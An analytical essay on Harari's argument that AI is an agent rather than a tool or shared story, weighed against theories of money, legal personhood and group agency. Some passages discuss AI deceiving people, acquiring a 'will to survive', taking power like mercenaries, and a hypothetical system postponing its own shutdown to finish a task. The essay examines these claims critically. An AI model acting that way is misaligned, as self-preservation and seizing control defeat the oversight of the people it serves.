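# Harari's argument that AI is an agent and not another shared myth

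## Shared stories and AI systems: what the argument compares

In *Sapiens* (2014), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that humans cooperate because they can believe in shared stories. According to his later book *Nexus* (2024), gods, nations and money affect the world only through the people who believe in them, whereas AI systems make decisions and produce new stories themselves. He told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that an AI system is an agent and not a tool. "Agent" here means a system that selects actions based on goals and information, though philosophers disagree about what else an agent needs.

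The contrast sets things like banknotes beside computer programs, so it depends on how each of them brings anything about.

### Three kinds of reality

In *Nexus*, Harari argues that people cannot keep up close bonds with more than a few hundred others, yet the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members and world trade links about 8 billion people, nearly all of them strangers. He explains this through what he calls "human-to-story chains", in which strangers can cooperate if they know the same story. He thinks this holds even where a living person seems to be at the centre. When Stalin's son Vasily traded on the family name, Stalin told him that neither of them was Stalin, and that Stalin was Soviet power, the figure in the newspapers and the portraits.

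Harari divides reality into three kinds to explain what sort of thing the Stalin of the portraits, a currency or a nation is. An asteroid is objective because it would be on its course even if nobody had ever seen it. Pain is subjective because it exists only in the awareness of whoever feels it. A currency is intersubjective, which means that it exists because many people accept it and act on that acceptance. It survives any one person's doubts but would disappear if everybody stopped treating it as money. Harari also puts laws, nations, corporations and gods in this class.

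Harari's three-layer division is older than *Nexus*. Some passages of *Sapiens* use only two layers. In one, which Mann copied into his notes on the book, Harari describes a "dual reality", with rivers, trees and lions on one side and gods, nations and corporations on the other. The book also uses the three-layer version, with radioactivity as its example of something objective. The blog Holding Pattern, which summarises these categories, notes that one person's change of belief makes almost no difference to something intersubjective. The scheme has its settled form by *Homo Deus*, the book that followed *Sapiens*. SuperSummary's study guide to *Homo Deus* lists the layers from the fourth chapter as the physical world, inner experience, and shared stories about entities such as money and nations.

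### What happens when someone pays with a banknote

Harari's favourite example of a shared story is money. He told Edwards (2024), in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, that it is the one story basically everybody believes, so a person can hand a stranger a worthless piece of paper and get bread in return.

In that exchange, a customer decides that she would rather have a loaf than the note in her purse, and she offers the note to the baker. He judges it genuine and decides to take it. He has no use for the paper itself, but he expects his flour supplier to accept it next week. If she does, it will be because of what she expects from her driver or her landlord. Earlier, central bank officials chose to issue the note, and legislators chose to make it legal tender. A person causes each step, and the note cannot make the baker hand over the loaf if he refuses it.

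People say that a euro "bought" bread or that a nation went to war. In such cases, which can be called belief-mediated action, people credit an entity with an effect that its believers or representatives produced through their choices. Vending machines are a less direct case because no person inspects the coin, but someone chose in advance which coins the machine would accept and what it would release for them.

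### How much belief a currency needs

A toy model makes the baker's reasoning exact. Suppose that accepting a token costs a seller 1, the value of the goods he gives up. The token brings him 2 if the next seller accepts it, and nothing if the next seller refuses. Let *p* be the share of sellers whom he expects to accept. His expected gain is then

2*p* − 1,

and refusing gives him 0. He should accept only if 2*p* − 1 is greater than 0, which means only if *p* is greater than one half. When he expects nine sellers in ten to accept, he gains 0.8 on average. At six in ten he gains 0.2, and at four in ten he loses 0.2.

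Suppose all thousand sellers in a town accept the token, and then a rumour spreads that confidence is slipping. Nobody thinks any worse of the paper itself, but each seller now expects only 45 per cent of the others to accept it. The expected gain from accepting is 2 × 0.45 − 1, or −0.1, so every seller refuses. The rumour was false when it started, but it becomes true because the sellers act on it. A single optimist cannot restore the currency, because he loses 1 each time he accepts a token that he cannot pass on.

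By the same arithmetic, one doubter has little effect. If a single baker in the town refuses the token while confidence is high, the baker loses some trade, but the other sellers still expect more than 99 per cent acceptance and keep accepting it.

The threshold of one half comes from the chosen numbers. If accepting the token costs *c* and passing it on pays *v*, the threshold is *c*/*v*. A state can also shift the threshold. Suppose one payment in five goes to a tax office that must take the token. The chance of passing it on becomes 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which exceeds one half when *p* exceeds 0.375. If more than half of all payments went to the tax office, sellers would accept the token whatever they expected other sellers to do, though this still relies on tax officials following the law.

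All this supports Harari's main point but corrects his wording. He told Edwards that money depends on everybody believing the same stories about it, and that everything collapses when people stop. In the model, a currency can collapse long before everybody has stopped believing. The belief that sustains it is also more a forecast of what other people will do than a story, and the forecast is correct while the currency works.

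### Searle's formula, and why a dollar is not simply a fiction

On that last point, Harari's terms come close to conflicting with the best-known philosophical account of money, which is John Searle's. Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, wanted to know how presidents and currencies can exist in a world of physical particles. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he starts from the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of printed paper (X) counts as twenty euros (Y) in the euro area (C). A penknife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but the note functions as money only because people collectively accept it as having that status. Searle calls this kind of function a status function.

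This short formula can be applied to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and the right sort of promise counts as entering a contract. Each new status brings what Searle calls deontic powers, meaning rights, duties and permissions. These give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. A debtor has a reason to pay on the due date even if he would rather keep the money.

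The toy model has gains and losses but no duties, and some of Searle's critics think that this is enough. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* (Larue, 2022) describes two such views. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis explain money by the incentives that lead people to treat an object in a certain way. Guala and Hindriks explain institutions in general as solutions to coordination problems. Searle replied that coordination is not enough to explain institutions, since people can row a boat in time with each other without creating one. This dispute matters little for Harari's contrast, because incentives and duties both work by getting people to act.

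Bank money was harder for Searle to explain because there is no piece of paper to serve as X. In a published exchange with him, *The Construction of Social Reality*, Barry Smith asked whether a blip on a computer disk really counts as money and suggested that readers try to buy something with it. Smith thought the blip only represents money. Searle came to agree, and shifted the emphasis of his theory from the object to the powers that people hold. Larue thinks he conceded too quickly, because bank records are stored on physical machines and the money would be gone if every bank lost every record. On either view, computers had kept records of who owns what for decades before anyone called them agents.

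Searle differs most from Harari over the word "fiction". Larue explains that something can be subjective in its mode of existence, meaning it would not exist without conscious beings, while statements about it are as objective as any others. "Copper is cheaper than gold" is true or false whatever the speaker feels, even though prices exist only among people, whereas "Gold is more beautiful than copper" is a matter of taste. A dollar is like the price of copper. It needs minds to exist, but someone who says he has twenty dollars in his wallet is either right or wrong, and if he is right, he has not been fooled.

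Harari could fairly answer that he never called money a lie. *Sapiens* distinguishes lies from what he calls an imagined reality, which everyone believes in and which affects the world for as long as they do. The dispute is therefore partly about wording. Searle would also object to the three kinds of reality, since he insists that there is one world and rejects dividing it into mental, physical and cultural realities. But Harari's scheme still holds if it is read as a list of the different ways things depend on minds.

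The word is more misleading when it is applied to gods. According to a review in The New Atlantis, *Sapiens* treats gods, ethical principles and limited liability corporations alike as things that people imagined and that do not objectively exist. Searle's formula shows why this grouping is odd. A certain man counts as pope in the Catholic Church because Catholics accept a procedure that makes him pope, but no believer holds that God exists because enough people accept him, in the way that a dollar is a dollar because enough people accept it. If the believers are right, God is objective in Harari's own sense and would exist even if everyone stopped believing in him. Harari thinks that there is no such being, and writes in *Nexus* that gods are a human invention. In a passage that QuoteWise reproduces, he also remarks that people readily call money intersubjective but resist saying the same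 of their own God.

Neither the formula nor the money model can settle that disagreement, but the comparison with AI doesn't require settling it. When a congregation builds a hospital in God's name, both sides can agree that its members lay the bricks. A believer may hold that God also acts in other ways, whereas a dollar has effects only through what people do.

### From a request to an effect

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to answer as an assistant. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that its outputs become actions. An AI persona is the character a language model presents to users, with a name, a manner and apparent values.

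Suppose the baker now uses such a system and types, "Order 50 kilos of bread flour, as cheap as you can get it, to arrive before Saturday."

1. The software around the model joins his sentence to text that a developer wrote earlier. That text gives the assistant a name and a friendly tone, and it describes two tools, one for looking up prices and one for placing orders.
2. The model calculates, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, how probable it is as the next one. The software picks one on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The result this time is a line in a fixed format that names the price tool and the goods wanted. Engineers call this a tool call. At this point it is still only text.
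3. An ordinary program reads the line, queries three suppliers and adds their answers to the text. The first asks 38 euros and promises delivery on Friday. The second asks 35 euros, for delivery on Friday or Saturday. The third asks 44 euros and can deliver on Thursday.
4. The model runs again on the longer text. Its output is a call to the ordering tool that names the first supplier.
5. The program sends the order, the supplier's system charges the baker's account, and on Friday a driver unloads the sacks.
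6. The model produces a cheerful message to tell the baker that his flour is on its way.

The baker has dealt only with the persona. A developer could give the same model different instructions and get a curt purchasing clerk with another name, who might well order the same flour. The agent is the model, tools and loop together. Without the tools, step 4 would have produced only a sentence on a screen, and the baker would have had to act on it himself.

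The payment in step 5 works just as the banknote did. The supplier lets the flour go in return for a change in some bank records because she expects other people to honour them. Step 4 is harder to describe. The baker never saw the three offers, and the developer has probably never heard of the suppliers. The second offer was cheaper but might have come a day late, and the output favoured the first. Perhaps the baker had already chosen when he wrote "before Saturday", and the rest was calculation on his behalf, much as the owner of a vending machine has already chosen which coins it will take. Perhaps the developers chose, by training the model as they did and giving it an ordering tool that asks nobody for confirmation. Or perhaps the system chose, as Harari would say. We can point to a person at every step of the banknote payment, but in the order for flour it is unclear at which step something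 chooses, and what does the choosing.

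## Harari's argument, step by step

Harari's answer to the puzzle of the flour order is that the system chose. That answer is one step in a longer argument, which he has made piecemeal in *Nexus* and in many talks and interviews. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Shared stories, such as gods, nations and currencies, have effects only through the people who believe in them or act for them.
2. AI systems make decisions.
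3. AI systems produce new ideas and stories.
4. No earlier technology or story did either of these things.
5. Therefore AI is a new kind of member of human information networks.

Harari uses the term "information network" for any large group that information holds together. He told Gardels that he sees the Catholic Church, the Soviet Union and the Roman Empire this way. In *Nexus* he distinguishes the members of a network from the connections between them. Members make decisions and come up with ideas, while connections, such as clay tablets and radio sets, only carry what the members produce.

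### Which steps carry the conclusion

On that definition, AI systems are members of the network if they make decisions and produce ideas, regardless of whether gods and money do the same. Harari needs the claim about shared stories only to show that AI is a *new* kind of member, since it would not be new if a nation could go to war without any person deciding that it should.

Harari also has to show that earlier machines were not agents, and he relies on examples. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he points out that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it or compose a new holy book.

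One good counterexample would refute the fourth step. An autopilot can correct a plane's course for hours while nobody touches the controls. If that counts as deciding, then a technology before AI made decisions. Harari could retreat to the weaker claim that nothing before AI both made decisions and produced ideas. His conclusion would still follow, because members do both and autopilots don't produce ideas, but he could no longer call AI the first technology to make decisions.

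Harari sometimes makes it true by definition that AI systems make decisions. He told Gardels that if people can anticipate everything a system will do, it is not AI. This definition excludes any program that predictably follows fixed rules, but Harari must still show that the products companies sell as AI meet it. Unpredictability is also poor evidence that a system makes decisions, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too.

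Harari doesn't always keep to his own definition of AI. In his interview with The Economist, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he calls cryptocurrencies "AI money" and says many people trust the bitcoin algorithm more than bankers. Yet bitcoin's software issues new coins on a schedule that anyone can look up years ahead, so by Harari's own test it is not AI. A bitcoin, like a banknote, buys things because people trust that others will accept it.

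### From "first tool" to "not a tool"

At a London festival in September 2023, Harari called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reports that he contrasted it with the atom bomb, since a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He still called AI a tool at this point.

By the time *Nexus* came out a year later, he had stopped using the noun. He told Gardels that every previous technology was a tool. People decide what to print with a printing press and which cities to bomb with an atom bomb, he said, but AI is starting to make such choices itself and will eventually choose which new AIs to develop. In his Barnes & Noble essay, he adds that AI produces ideas as well as making decisions. The IMF's *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* (2024) introduces his podcast interview with the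 same concern about what happens to societies built on shared stories once humans no longer write the stories.

Harari kept calling AI a "first" after he stopped calling it a "tool". Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) reports that he said in March 2025 that AI is "the first technology that can make decisions on its own". Infobae's *El mayor experimento social de la historia* (2025) reports that three months later, at a Wall Street Journal event in London, he said AI is an agent in the sense that it can make decisions independently of people, and that it can also invent ideas, learn and change by itself. He said that an AI weapon could design the next generation of weapons, which an atom bomb cannot do.

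Harari was still calling AI an agent rather than a tool in 2026. Speaking to El País in July, as Infobae reports, he compared a knife, which cannot decide whether to cut a salad or a person, with an armed drone that picks its own targets. In London on 5 October he told the journalist Maria Ressa that "AIs are agents, not tools". In The Nerve's edited extract of that conversation, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he defines a tool as something in our hands that empowers us. He contrasts AI with nuclear energy, because people decide whether nuclear energy produces cheap electricity or kills millions.

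Harari has given the same reason since 2023, which is that AI makes decisions. Only the label has changed, and the old one was arguably better. A thing can be both a tool and an agent. A shepherd uses a dog to move sheep, and the dog chooses which way to run. Similarly, the baker used his ordering system as a tool, and it still picked the supplier, if Harari is right. Saying that AI is "not a tool" suggests that nobody uses it, which is false of the systems that banks, armies and bakers run today.

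Harari is more careful when he discusses particular cases. In the interview where he said AI starts to decide which cities to bomb, Gardels asked him about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Harari described two camps. One said soldiers bombed what the AI selected with very little checking, and the other said analysts reviewed each target thoroughly. He said he was not sure which to believe and that practice had probably varied during the war. He was similarly careful in a later interview with The Economist. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* quotes him as saying that people still pull the trigger but AI increasingly selects the targets.

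More recently, Harari has focused less on who makes decisions and more on whether people can understand them. He told The Economist that the human financial system controls the lives of cows and chickens, which have no idea that finance exists, and that people will probably be in the same position within ten years. The same worry appears in *On the Eve of Abundance* (The Humanist Review, 18 November 2026), his conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, about whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. This worry goes beyond the numbered argument, because a system could make decisions that people understand, and people already fail to understand things that make no decisions, such as the weather.

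### The Davos speech

Harari drew the contrast between AI and shared stories most directly at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 22 January 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he builds up to asking the political leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons.

Harari began by saying that AI is an agent, "a knife that can decide by itself" what to cut. He added that it is creative enough to invent new knives and new kinds of music, medicine and money, and that it can lie.

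Harari then responded to people who call AI glorified autocomplete. He asked them to watch the next word arrive in their own minds and consider whether they know where it came from. He said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. The exercise shows that people cannot trace their own words to a source, but people and language models may still produce words by different processes.

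From this he concluded that AI will take over everything made of words, including law, books and religion. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, that shared stories work only through people. A court order is made of words, but it takes away someone's house only when a bailiff enforces it. If that first step is right, skill with words gives AI a great deal of influence over judges, bailiffs and believers, but those people still have to act on the stories.

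Harari said that most of the words in people's minds will soon come from machines. As an example, he said he had heard that day that AIs had coined the name "the watchers" for human beings, but he gave no source.

Towards the end of the speech, Harari compared AIs with legal persons. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as having rights and duties, such as the right to own property or file a lawsuit, whether or not it has a mind. His examples were corporations such as Alphabet (Google's parent company), rivers in New Zealand, and certain gods in India. Until now, he said, such recognition was "just legal fiction". When Alphabet decides to buy another company, or a Hindu god decides to sue, human executives, shareholders or trustees actually make the decision. "It is different with AIs," he said, because they can make decisions by themselves and therefore function as persons.

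Harari argued that legal personhood, which has always needed a human being behind it, might soon work without one. He told the audience that AIs are obviously not persons, since they have neither a body nor a mind. He asked what other countries would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs as legal persons and those AIs opened corporations, devised financial products too complex to regulate, or founded a religion. He added that bots on social media have functioned as persons for at least a decade.

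In January 2026, Harari said that AIs can already make decisions, but that they "will soon" be able to make the ones needed to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a corporation. So the contrast with Alphabet's executives was partly a forecast. Gods have always depended on trustees to do everything for them, and Harari expected that AI would not need such people.

### A god and a river before the law

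Harari spent only a sentence each on the rivers and the gods, but real cases bear him out on who does the deciding.

Indian courts have long accepted that a Hindu deity can be a legal person and own property. The best-known example is Ram Lalla, the infant form of the god Rama, whom Hindus worship at Ayodhya in northern India. Many Hindus regard a site there as Rama's birthplace, and a mosque stood on it until a crowd tore it down in 1992. In 1989 Deoki Nandan Agarwal, a retired judge, had sued for the site in the deity's name as its "next friend", the legal term for someone who conducts a case for a party who cannot, such as a small child.

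Agarwal chose to sue, and he and his lawyers signed the papers. He could have decided not to, and the court could have refused to let him act for the deity. The judges also had choices. In 2010 a lower court divided the site among three parties, but in November 2019 five judges of India's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand the whole site to a trust that would build a temple there. They recognised Ram Lalla as a legal person but refused to recognise the land itself, which Agarwal had also named as a plaintiff. A devout Hindu may believe that Rama guided all of them, but even then the guidance reached the court through people.

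The Whanganui River became a legal person through New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017, which settled a long-standing claim by the Māori tribes who live along it. The Act creates an office, Te Pou Tupua, to act in the river's name. Two people hold it, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government. Negotiators signed the settlement, members of parliament voted for the Act, and the two office-holders now make agreements and sign documents on the river's behalf. Any of these people could have chosen differently, and the river would have kept flowing to the sea. Many Māori of the Whanganui regard the river as an ancestor and a living being, so "legal fiction" is Harari's description and not theirs, but on either view people make the river's legal decisions.

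The baker chose to order flour and set the deadline, but nobody signed anything, because a program sent the order from his account. He could have chosen otherwise until he sent his request. After that, the order could have gone to the second supplier without anyone changing their mind, because the software picks each word according to probabilities and another run might have produced another name. Ram Lalla's lawsuit could not have changed without a person changing their mind. If Agarwal had lost interest on the morning he was due to file, there would have been no lawsuit.

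This comparison supports part of Harari's argument by showing that the human choices did not settle which supplier got the order. It does not establish that the system *decided*, because the baker could also have left the result open by tossing a coin.

### Chains of communication

In *Nexus*, Harari explains what AI changes by tracing who or what passes information to whom. The oldest chains are human-to-human, as when one villager tells another not to trust a third. Human-to-story chains then allowed strangers to cooperate. Harari told Gardels that a lone physicist cannot build an atom bomb. She needs miners, engineers and farmers, perhaps millions of them, and an ideology or a religion gives them a reason to join in.

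Stories and documents can make a chain far longer, but a person has to link any two of them. A scripture leads to a commentary only if someone reads the scripture and writes the commentary. Computers remove that requirement in two ways. In a computer-to-human chain, a program produces the text or picks what a person will see, as when the assistant tells the baker that his flour is coming. A computer-to-computer chain has no people in it. In an example from *Nexus*, one computer posts a false news story, another identifies it as false and warns other computers, and a third interprets this activity as the start of a political crisis and sells shares. Further computers react to the sale, and a market falls within seconds, before anyone has noticed.

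However, banks' computers were settling direct debits with each other overnight long before language models existed. They passed on payments under rules that people had fixed, so in Harari's terms they were connections. Running without people in the chain is therefore not enough to make computers members. They must also select or invent something that the people who set them up left open, which brings the argument back to its second and third steps.

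Harari does not think a member has to be powerful in its own right. He asked Gardels to picture the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States dropped into the savannah, where she would be weaker than any lion. Inside the American legal system she is stronger than all the lions in the world, because she knows which levers to press. He expects AI to gain power in the same way, as millions of "AI bureaucrats" inside banks, armies and universities. He considers the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films a distraction. The comparison is good, but it also limits his claim, because the lawyer's levers work when clerks, judges and companies respond to her, and an AI bureaucrat would depend on much the same people.

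### Intelligence without feeling

Harari separates intelligence from consciousness. In the El País interview, he defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems and consciousness as the ability to feel. He said AI has a great deal of intelligence but no consciousness. In his example, AI can describe love better than any poet because it has read all the love poems, but it does not feel love. He gave The Economist a narrower definition of consciousness as the capacity to suffer. At Davos he was more cautious and said only that there is, for now, "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything".

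His argument works equally well with the flat denial and with the cautious version, because none of its steps depends on feeling. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on loans and the system turns down the baker. He goes without a new oven whether the system felt contempt, pity or nothing. The same is true of new ideas, since a financial product that no regulator can understand is equally hard to regulate whether or not its inventor felt proud of it.

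Some philosophers hold that only conscious things can decide or act, and they would reject the second step. Harari could drop the word "decide" and say instead that AI systems *select* among options that no person has looked at. His worries about banks and armies would be just as serious. He could not claim that a system without consciousness deserves blame for what it selects, but the numbered argument does not depend on blame.

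Harari's claim about survival is stronger than his argument needs. At Davos he said that four billion years of evolution had shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. He added that the last four years had shown that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", but he did not name an experiment. Shortly afterwards he made his remark about zero evidence of feeling, so "will" cannot mean a felt desire unless he was contradicting himself.

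The claim can be read more modestly. Suppose the baker's system is due to shut down at midnight, before the last supplier has replied, and it postpones the shutdown to finish the order. It keeps itself running only to get flour, which is a derived goal, meaning one it has because a designer or user gave it. A will to survive suggests a system that tries to keep existing even when no task requires it. The comparison with evolution does little to establish that AI has such a will. Animals that struggled to stay alive left more offspring, whereas developers train language models on human writing and then reward the answers they prefer. A model might pick up the language of self-preservation from that writing, and might even act on it, but we can't learn whether it does from how animals evolved.

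Harari gave a better version of the point to El País. He said an AI might push people aside the way people push animals aside when they clear a forest to build a city. It would do so without malice, to get more electricity for more computing power. A system with a derived goal and no interest in its own existence could do the same.

### Two ways of being first

Harari makes different claims about what is new about AI. At Keio he called it the first technology that can decide, which compares it with other machines. In *Nexus* he makes the broader claim that AI is the first non-human member of the network, which compares it with everything in the network that is not a person.

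The broader claim, that AI is the first non-human agent in the network, is easier to refute than the narrower claim that it is the first machine there to decide. The broader claim implies the narrower one because it rules out all earlier non-human agents, including machines, but the narrower claim does not rule out animals. A program that approved or refused loans in the 1990s would count against both claims, if what it did was deciding. A guard dog would count only against the broader one. It chooses when to bark, and its owner acts on the information, but it is not a technology in the ordinary sense. Harari can reply that dogs neither follow stories nor make them up. He seems to have had animals in mind when he told Gardels that people must now contend, for the first time, with a "very intelligent" agent. At Davos he used another version, that until a few years ago nothing on earth except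 humans could use words, and dogs are not a counterexample to it.

Companies are a harder case for Harari's argument than dogs. They are not human, they have belonged to the network for centuries, and they constantly produce words. At Davos, Harari grouped Alphabet with the river and the god because its executives and shareholders make its decisions. But a board can vote for a plan that no director would have chosen alone, which makes it much less obvious whose decision it was.

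## Whether states and companies were artificial agents first

If a company can decide something that none of its executives or shareholders decided, human networks had non-human members long before they had computers, and Harari is wrong to call AI a new kind of member. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are group agents, meaning that their procedures give them judgments and goals that can differ from those of their members. They base much of their case on a puzzle about voting.

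### Three loan officers and an oven

Suppose the baker asks a bank for money to buy a new oven, and a committee of three officers handles his application. The bank's rule is to lend if and only if his income covers the repayments (*p*) and the oven would fetch enough if the bank had to sell it (*q*). The officers read the same file and disagree.

| Officer | *p*: income is enough | *q*: oven is good security | *p* and *q*: lend |
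|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The committee votes two to one that his income is enough, two to one that the oven is good security, and two to one that these are not both true. The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each officer's own judgments are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

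If the committee votes only on the loan itself, the baker is refused, and the committee has no reason to give him, because a majority thinks his income is fine and a majority thinks the oven is fine. If it votes on *p* and *q* separately and applies the bank's rule to the results, he gets a loan that two of the three officers think he should not have.

One unexplained refusal does little harm, but a bank handles hundreds of applications and builds up a record of past answers. Suppose the committee records in March that this model of oven is good security. In June a second baker offers the same model, and everyone agrees that her income is ample. The bank's rule and its record now commit it to lending, even if two officers would rather not. A group that wants to stand by its earlier judgments must sometimes overrule a majority of its members.

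List and Pettit proved that a cleverer voting system will not help. They showed that no procedure can do all of the following:

- cope with any combination of views, as long as each member is consistent;
- count all members equally;
- settle every question by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that question;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group has to give up at least one of these demands. If it lets the chairman decide everything, it gives up equality. If it votes on *p* and *q* and deduces the answer about the loan, it gives up the third demand, because nobody's opinion about the loan counts.

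Lawyers noticed before philosophers did that a group's votes on the reasons for a decision can contradict its vote on the decision itself. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) uses an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore want a retrial, but neither ground has a majority. If the court votes on each ground separately, the appellant loses even though most of the judges favor a retrial.

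In both cases at least one member agrees with the result, but with a third condition for the loan, the group can reach a result that no member agrees with. Suppose the third condition, *r*, is that the baker has enough experience, and that A accepts only *p* and *q*, B only *q* and *r*, and C only *p* and *r*. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the bank lends, even though each officer would have turned the baker down if deciding alone.

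No single officer decided to lend. All three chose how to vote, and earlier managers chose the rule. Those choices explain how the loan came about, but none of them was a choice to lend to this baker. Harari is right that people do all the work in a company, but it does not follow that every decision is made by some person in it. His description fits a firm in which the chief executive decides and everyone else complies, but not this committee.

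### From a stray verdict to an agent

The dilemma shows only that a verdict might not belong to any of the members. Showing that it belongs to the bank requires a further argument, because a pair of dice can also produce a result that nobody chose.

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an agent needs a way of representing how things are, goals, and the capacity to act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. In a bank, the files and minutes record what the bank takes to be true, the lending policy sets its goals, and the clerks act on both when they move money.

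One might object that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is just shorthand for what its managers intend. List answers that economists use the same rational choice models for firms as for individuals, and that scholars of international relations use them for states, as when they treated the Cold War as a game between two players. He argues that if nobody can explain a thing's behaviour without assuming it has some property, that is a provisional reason to think it has the property. Physicists have the same kind of reason for believing in electromagnetic fields.

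List does not count every group as an agent. He excludes the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, and also workers on strike. The strikers cooperate, but he thinks each of them still acts as an individual.

The weakest part of his argument is the claim that explanations cannot do without group agents. In the two-condition case, officer B might want the bank to refuse the loan. He sees that an honest vote for *p* would get the baker the loan, so he votes against it. Then *p* fails by two votes to one and the bank refuses. Its minutes record that the baker's income is too low, which only C believes. The bank refused because B voted to get the outcome he wanted, and an explanation that cites the bank's view of the baker's income misses this.

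Other critics challenge the proof. Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that its axioms neither describe how groups form judgments nor set a standard they ought to meet. Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* with the work of the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who studies how individuals come to share intentions.

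These objections probably reduce the number of real group agents. Many boards contain someone like B, and only people with inside knowledge can tell his manoeuvres from the board's judgment. But the objections don't restore Harari's general claim about companies, because the officers sometimes vote honestly, and then the bank may lend even though no officer is in favour.

Whether a company is an agent affects who can be blamed when something goes wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. As List recounts, following Pettit, an inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that the organisation itself can bear some of the blame, and that the blame due to each person need not add up to the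 blame for the disaster. It should add up if a company's conduct is only the sum of what its people do.

### The artificial man

The idea that people had built an artificial agent is much older than the computer. Hobbes begins *Leviathan* (1651) with machines that move themselves by springs and wheels, as a watch does, and asks why we should not say that they have an artificial life. He writes that the heart is only a spring and the joints are wheels. In his account, people have gone further and made an "artificial man", the state, which is larger and stronger than a natural man and exists to protect him.

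Later in the book, Hobbes explains how people create the state. Each person agrees with every other to hand over his right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, and to authorise whatever that man or assembly does. Hobbes calls the result a "mortal god", which ranks below the immortal God.

David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, builds on this comparison in *The Handover* (2023), arguing that people have been making superhuman artificial agents, such as India, BP and Amazon, since the seventeenth century. In his view, these agents already transformed human life once, through economic growth and longer lives as well as world wars, and then built the computers that may transform it again. He does not count ancient Rome as one of these agents. He thinks modern states and companies are machine-like because people can copy their design between places as different as Denmark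 and South Korea, and because it works whoever staffs it.

Runciman limits the comparison. He says the state is not a robot, because nobody can touch it. The historian George Dyson has read *Leviathan* as a forecast of something like a neural network, with the state as a thinking machine made of many minds. Runciman rejects this reading because Hobbes never gives the state an intelligence of its own and thought groups were usually stupider than their members. But the state's decisions have consequences on a scale that no individual could manage.

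Runciman's argument is therefore a weaker objection to Harari's than his subtitle, *How We Gave Control of our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*, suggests. Members, in Harari's sense, both make decisions and come up with ideas. A state that acts on a vast scale but is no cleverer than the people in charge of it is a forerunner of AI in its power, but it is doubtful whether it is one in its judgment. List and Pettit's committee is a stronger counterexample, though it is much smaller than a state.

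Runciman's history undercuts one of Harari's warnings. In his Davos talk, which Digital Watch transcribed, Harari told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost his country to them. Harari said leaders understand that mercenaries may rebel but do not see that an AI system could take power in the same way. The East India Company is a closer precedent than the Anglo-Saxons, because it was an artificial thing that people set up for a limited purpose and then lost control of. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in spices and other goods. Two centuries later it had its own army and ruled much of India, and the British government removed it from power only in 1858, after a rebellion.

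In the prologue to *Nexus*, where he summarises *Homo Deus*, Harari himself describes animals, states and markets as information networks that absorb data, make decisions and release data back. He may only be reporting how scientists talk. But if a market can make decisions, AI was not the first thing people made that could do so.

### The person who can refuse

List thinks companies and AI are deeply alike. In his view, brains, circuits and organisations are three kinds of hardware on which an agent can run, so a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of chips. He borrows the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other procedures that work like programs. The idea has other supporters. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the agenda of a conference in Oxford,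 includes a keynote lecture by Kendy Hess on organisational structure as a form of AI technology.

But List, a leading defender of group agency, also points out a difference that supports Harari's argument. People *constitute* a group agent, whereas they only *cause* an AI system. The bank does nothing if all its directors, officers and clerks stay at home, but the baker's ordering system can still order flour if all its developers do. List compares the developers to parents, who shape their children but are not parts of them. He comes close to Harari's conclusion when he writes that, with AI systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own, we are dealing with artefacts as genuine decision-makers "perhaps for the first time in human history".

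Harari's best reply would be that even if the committee's verdict belonged to no officer, a person still had to carry out each step and could have refused, just as Agarwal could have declined to sue on behalf of Ram Lalla. An AI system carries out the steps itself, without a person who could refuse.

The power to refuse can matter a great deal. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors so. He was right, because sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. An automatic link between the satellites and the high command would have passed the warning on.

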